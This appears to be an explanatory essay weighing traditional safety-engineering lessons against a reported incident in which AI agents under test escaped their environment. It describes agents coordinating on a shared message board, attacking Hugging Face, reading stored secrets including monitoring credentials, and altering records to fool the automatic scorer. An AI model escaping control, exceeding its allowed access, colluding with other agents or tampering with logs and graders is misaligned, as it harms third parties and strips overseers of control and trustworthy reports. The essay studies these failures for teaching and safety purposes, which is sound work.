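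Other companies may have been unaware of many more such cases. California's complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 occasions when it lost control of agents in testing, but had made only 27 public. IBTimes UK cautions that this doesn't mean 80 successful attacks. But others can learn from failed attempts too. If the figures are right, people outside the company couldn't learn from about two thirds of the cases.

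### Is AI too different for the old lessons?

Kroll and colleagues think much of the current concern about AI rests on the mistaken belief that AI is so alien that safety has to be reinvented. Strange behaviour is common in complex systems. On one space shuttle mission, a crack made a circuit part behave like a different kind of part, and the control modules interpreted the same sensors differently. They think such a surprise shows that people didn't understand the system and isn't evidence of new powers.

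They also point out that technology companies already run huge, constantly changing systems reliably. The discipline is called site reliability engineering, and its main tool is an error budget. A service that may be down 0.1% of the time can be offline for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once a team has used up this time, it has to postpone new features. The budget works because managers accept the limit before they know which launch it will delay. If OpenAI had agreed beforehand that any unexplained contact between agents stops a test, the on-call staff on 27 June would not have had to decide for themselves whether to stop it.

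The breach supports much of this. A shared login, an exposed server and a restart after an incomplete repair would have worried a security engineer long before language models existed. OpenAI writes that groups of agents "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions". In a later OpenAI experiment, models tried to compromise infrastructure over 100 times less often when they worked with the instructions and software OpenAI uses in its products. If that result holds, the system around a model greatly affects how dangerous it is, as Kroll and colleagues would expect.

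People who think AI is different can point out that the agents, unlike a replaced valve, could look for another way out after the repair. They found one about a day after the tests restarted. METR counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, where they sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. One agent assigned work to many others, and some risked ruining their own scores to gather information for the group.

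Communication between agents undermines the assumption that failures are independent. Suppose each of 1,200 agents has a one in 1,000 chance of finding a way out. If they work separately, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 70%. If they share a message board, that agent can then tell the rest how it got out. Safety engineers know that a common cause, such as the budget cuts at Bhopal, can lead to several failures, but agents can also learn from one another how to escape, which equipment such as pumps cannot do.

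Agents can also interfere with the evidence. METR found that agents had altered records of what they had done in about 7% of the transcripts it examined, mostly as small trials of the technique. OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. These statements are hard to reconcile, and METR had not seen OpenAI's report before both were published. Either way, these agents were trying to create a misleading record, whereas the misleading light at Three Mile Island resulted from poor design.

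Tests become less informative for the same reason. An engineer can open a valve 10,000 times and estimate how often it will stick in service. A model that reasons about how a test will be scored may score well without having the quality the test is meant to measure. The breach is weaker evidence that models deceive people, because METR found that the agents' reasoning about altering records was always aimed at the automatic scorer.

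Agents can cause this kind of harm without malice. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But the agents often recognised in their written reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and most of those active on the board joined in anyway. A few refused, and one wrote, "clearly unethical. We won't." Training models to refuse more often could therefore reduce the danger, though it would improve only one component of the system.

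Kroll and colleagues have a good reply to the comparison with valves, since accident research has always covered people as well as equipment. The KLM captain at Tenerife was pursuing a goal, and crews who know they are being assessed may behave better than usual. Security engineers have also long assumed an opponent who adapts to their defences. In July, unusually, the opponent was the system under test, running on the company's own computers.

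Their refusal to discuss risk "from AI" is harder to defend after the breach. No outsider attacked OpenAI, and nobody told the agents to break into anything. A class could not explain why the repair of 5 July failed without asking what the agents were trying to achieve. But it is just as easy to focus too much on the agents. OpenAI's description of the breach as a "warning shot" about highly capable agents is fair, though it can draw attention away from the alert that its staff dismissed in June.

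### Which lessons survive

The rule that harmless precursors deserve a full investigation still applies to AI, and probably matters more there. On 8 May an agent tried to use the package server to reach the internet and failed, but it left a file behind. Later that month, other agents found similar files and began using them to communicate. So, unlike a jammed valve, a blocked attempt by an agent can make the next attempt easier.

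The lesson of measuring a system's true state instead of trusting its own report also carries over, but the agent must not be able to reach the instrument. On 19 July agents read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's systems, including credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool. OpenAI now wants its controls to be independent of each other and assumes that models may attack them. Nuclear plants use the same principle of defence in depth, but here the layers have to withstand an agent that looks for their weak points.

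Kletz's advice to remove a hazard instead of guarding it is still good. OpenAI rebuilt the package server on 6 July and agents got through it again, so on 20 July it removed the server from the research environment. OpenAI is also training models to stop and report when a task is broken, which would remove one of the reasons to look for a way out.

The usual approach to repairs needs the most revision. When a mechanical part fails, engineers can often replace it, test it and restart the plant. After an agent has escaped, they also need to know what it was trying to reach, whether it still has a reason to try, and what it may have left for other agents. A teacher could stop the story on the evening of 5 July, ask students to write down their conditions for restarting the tests, and check whether they repeat OpenAI's mistake of requiring only repairs to the server.
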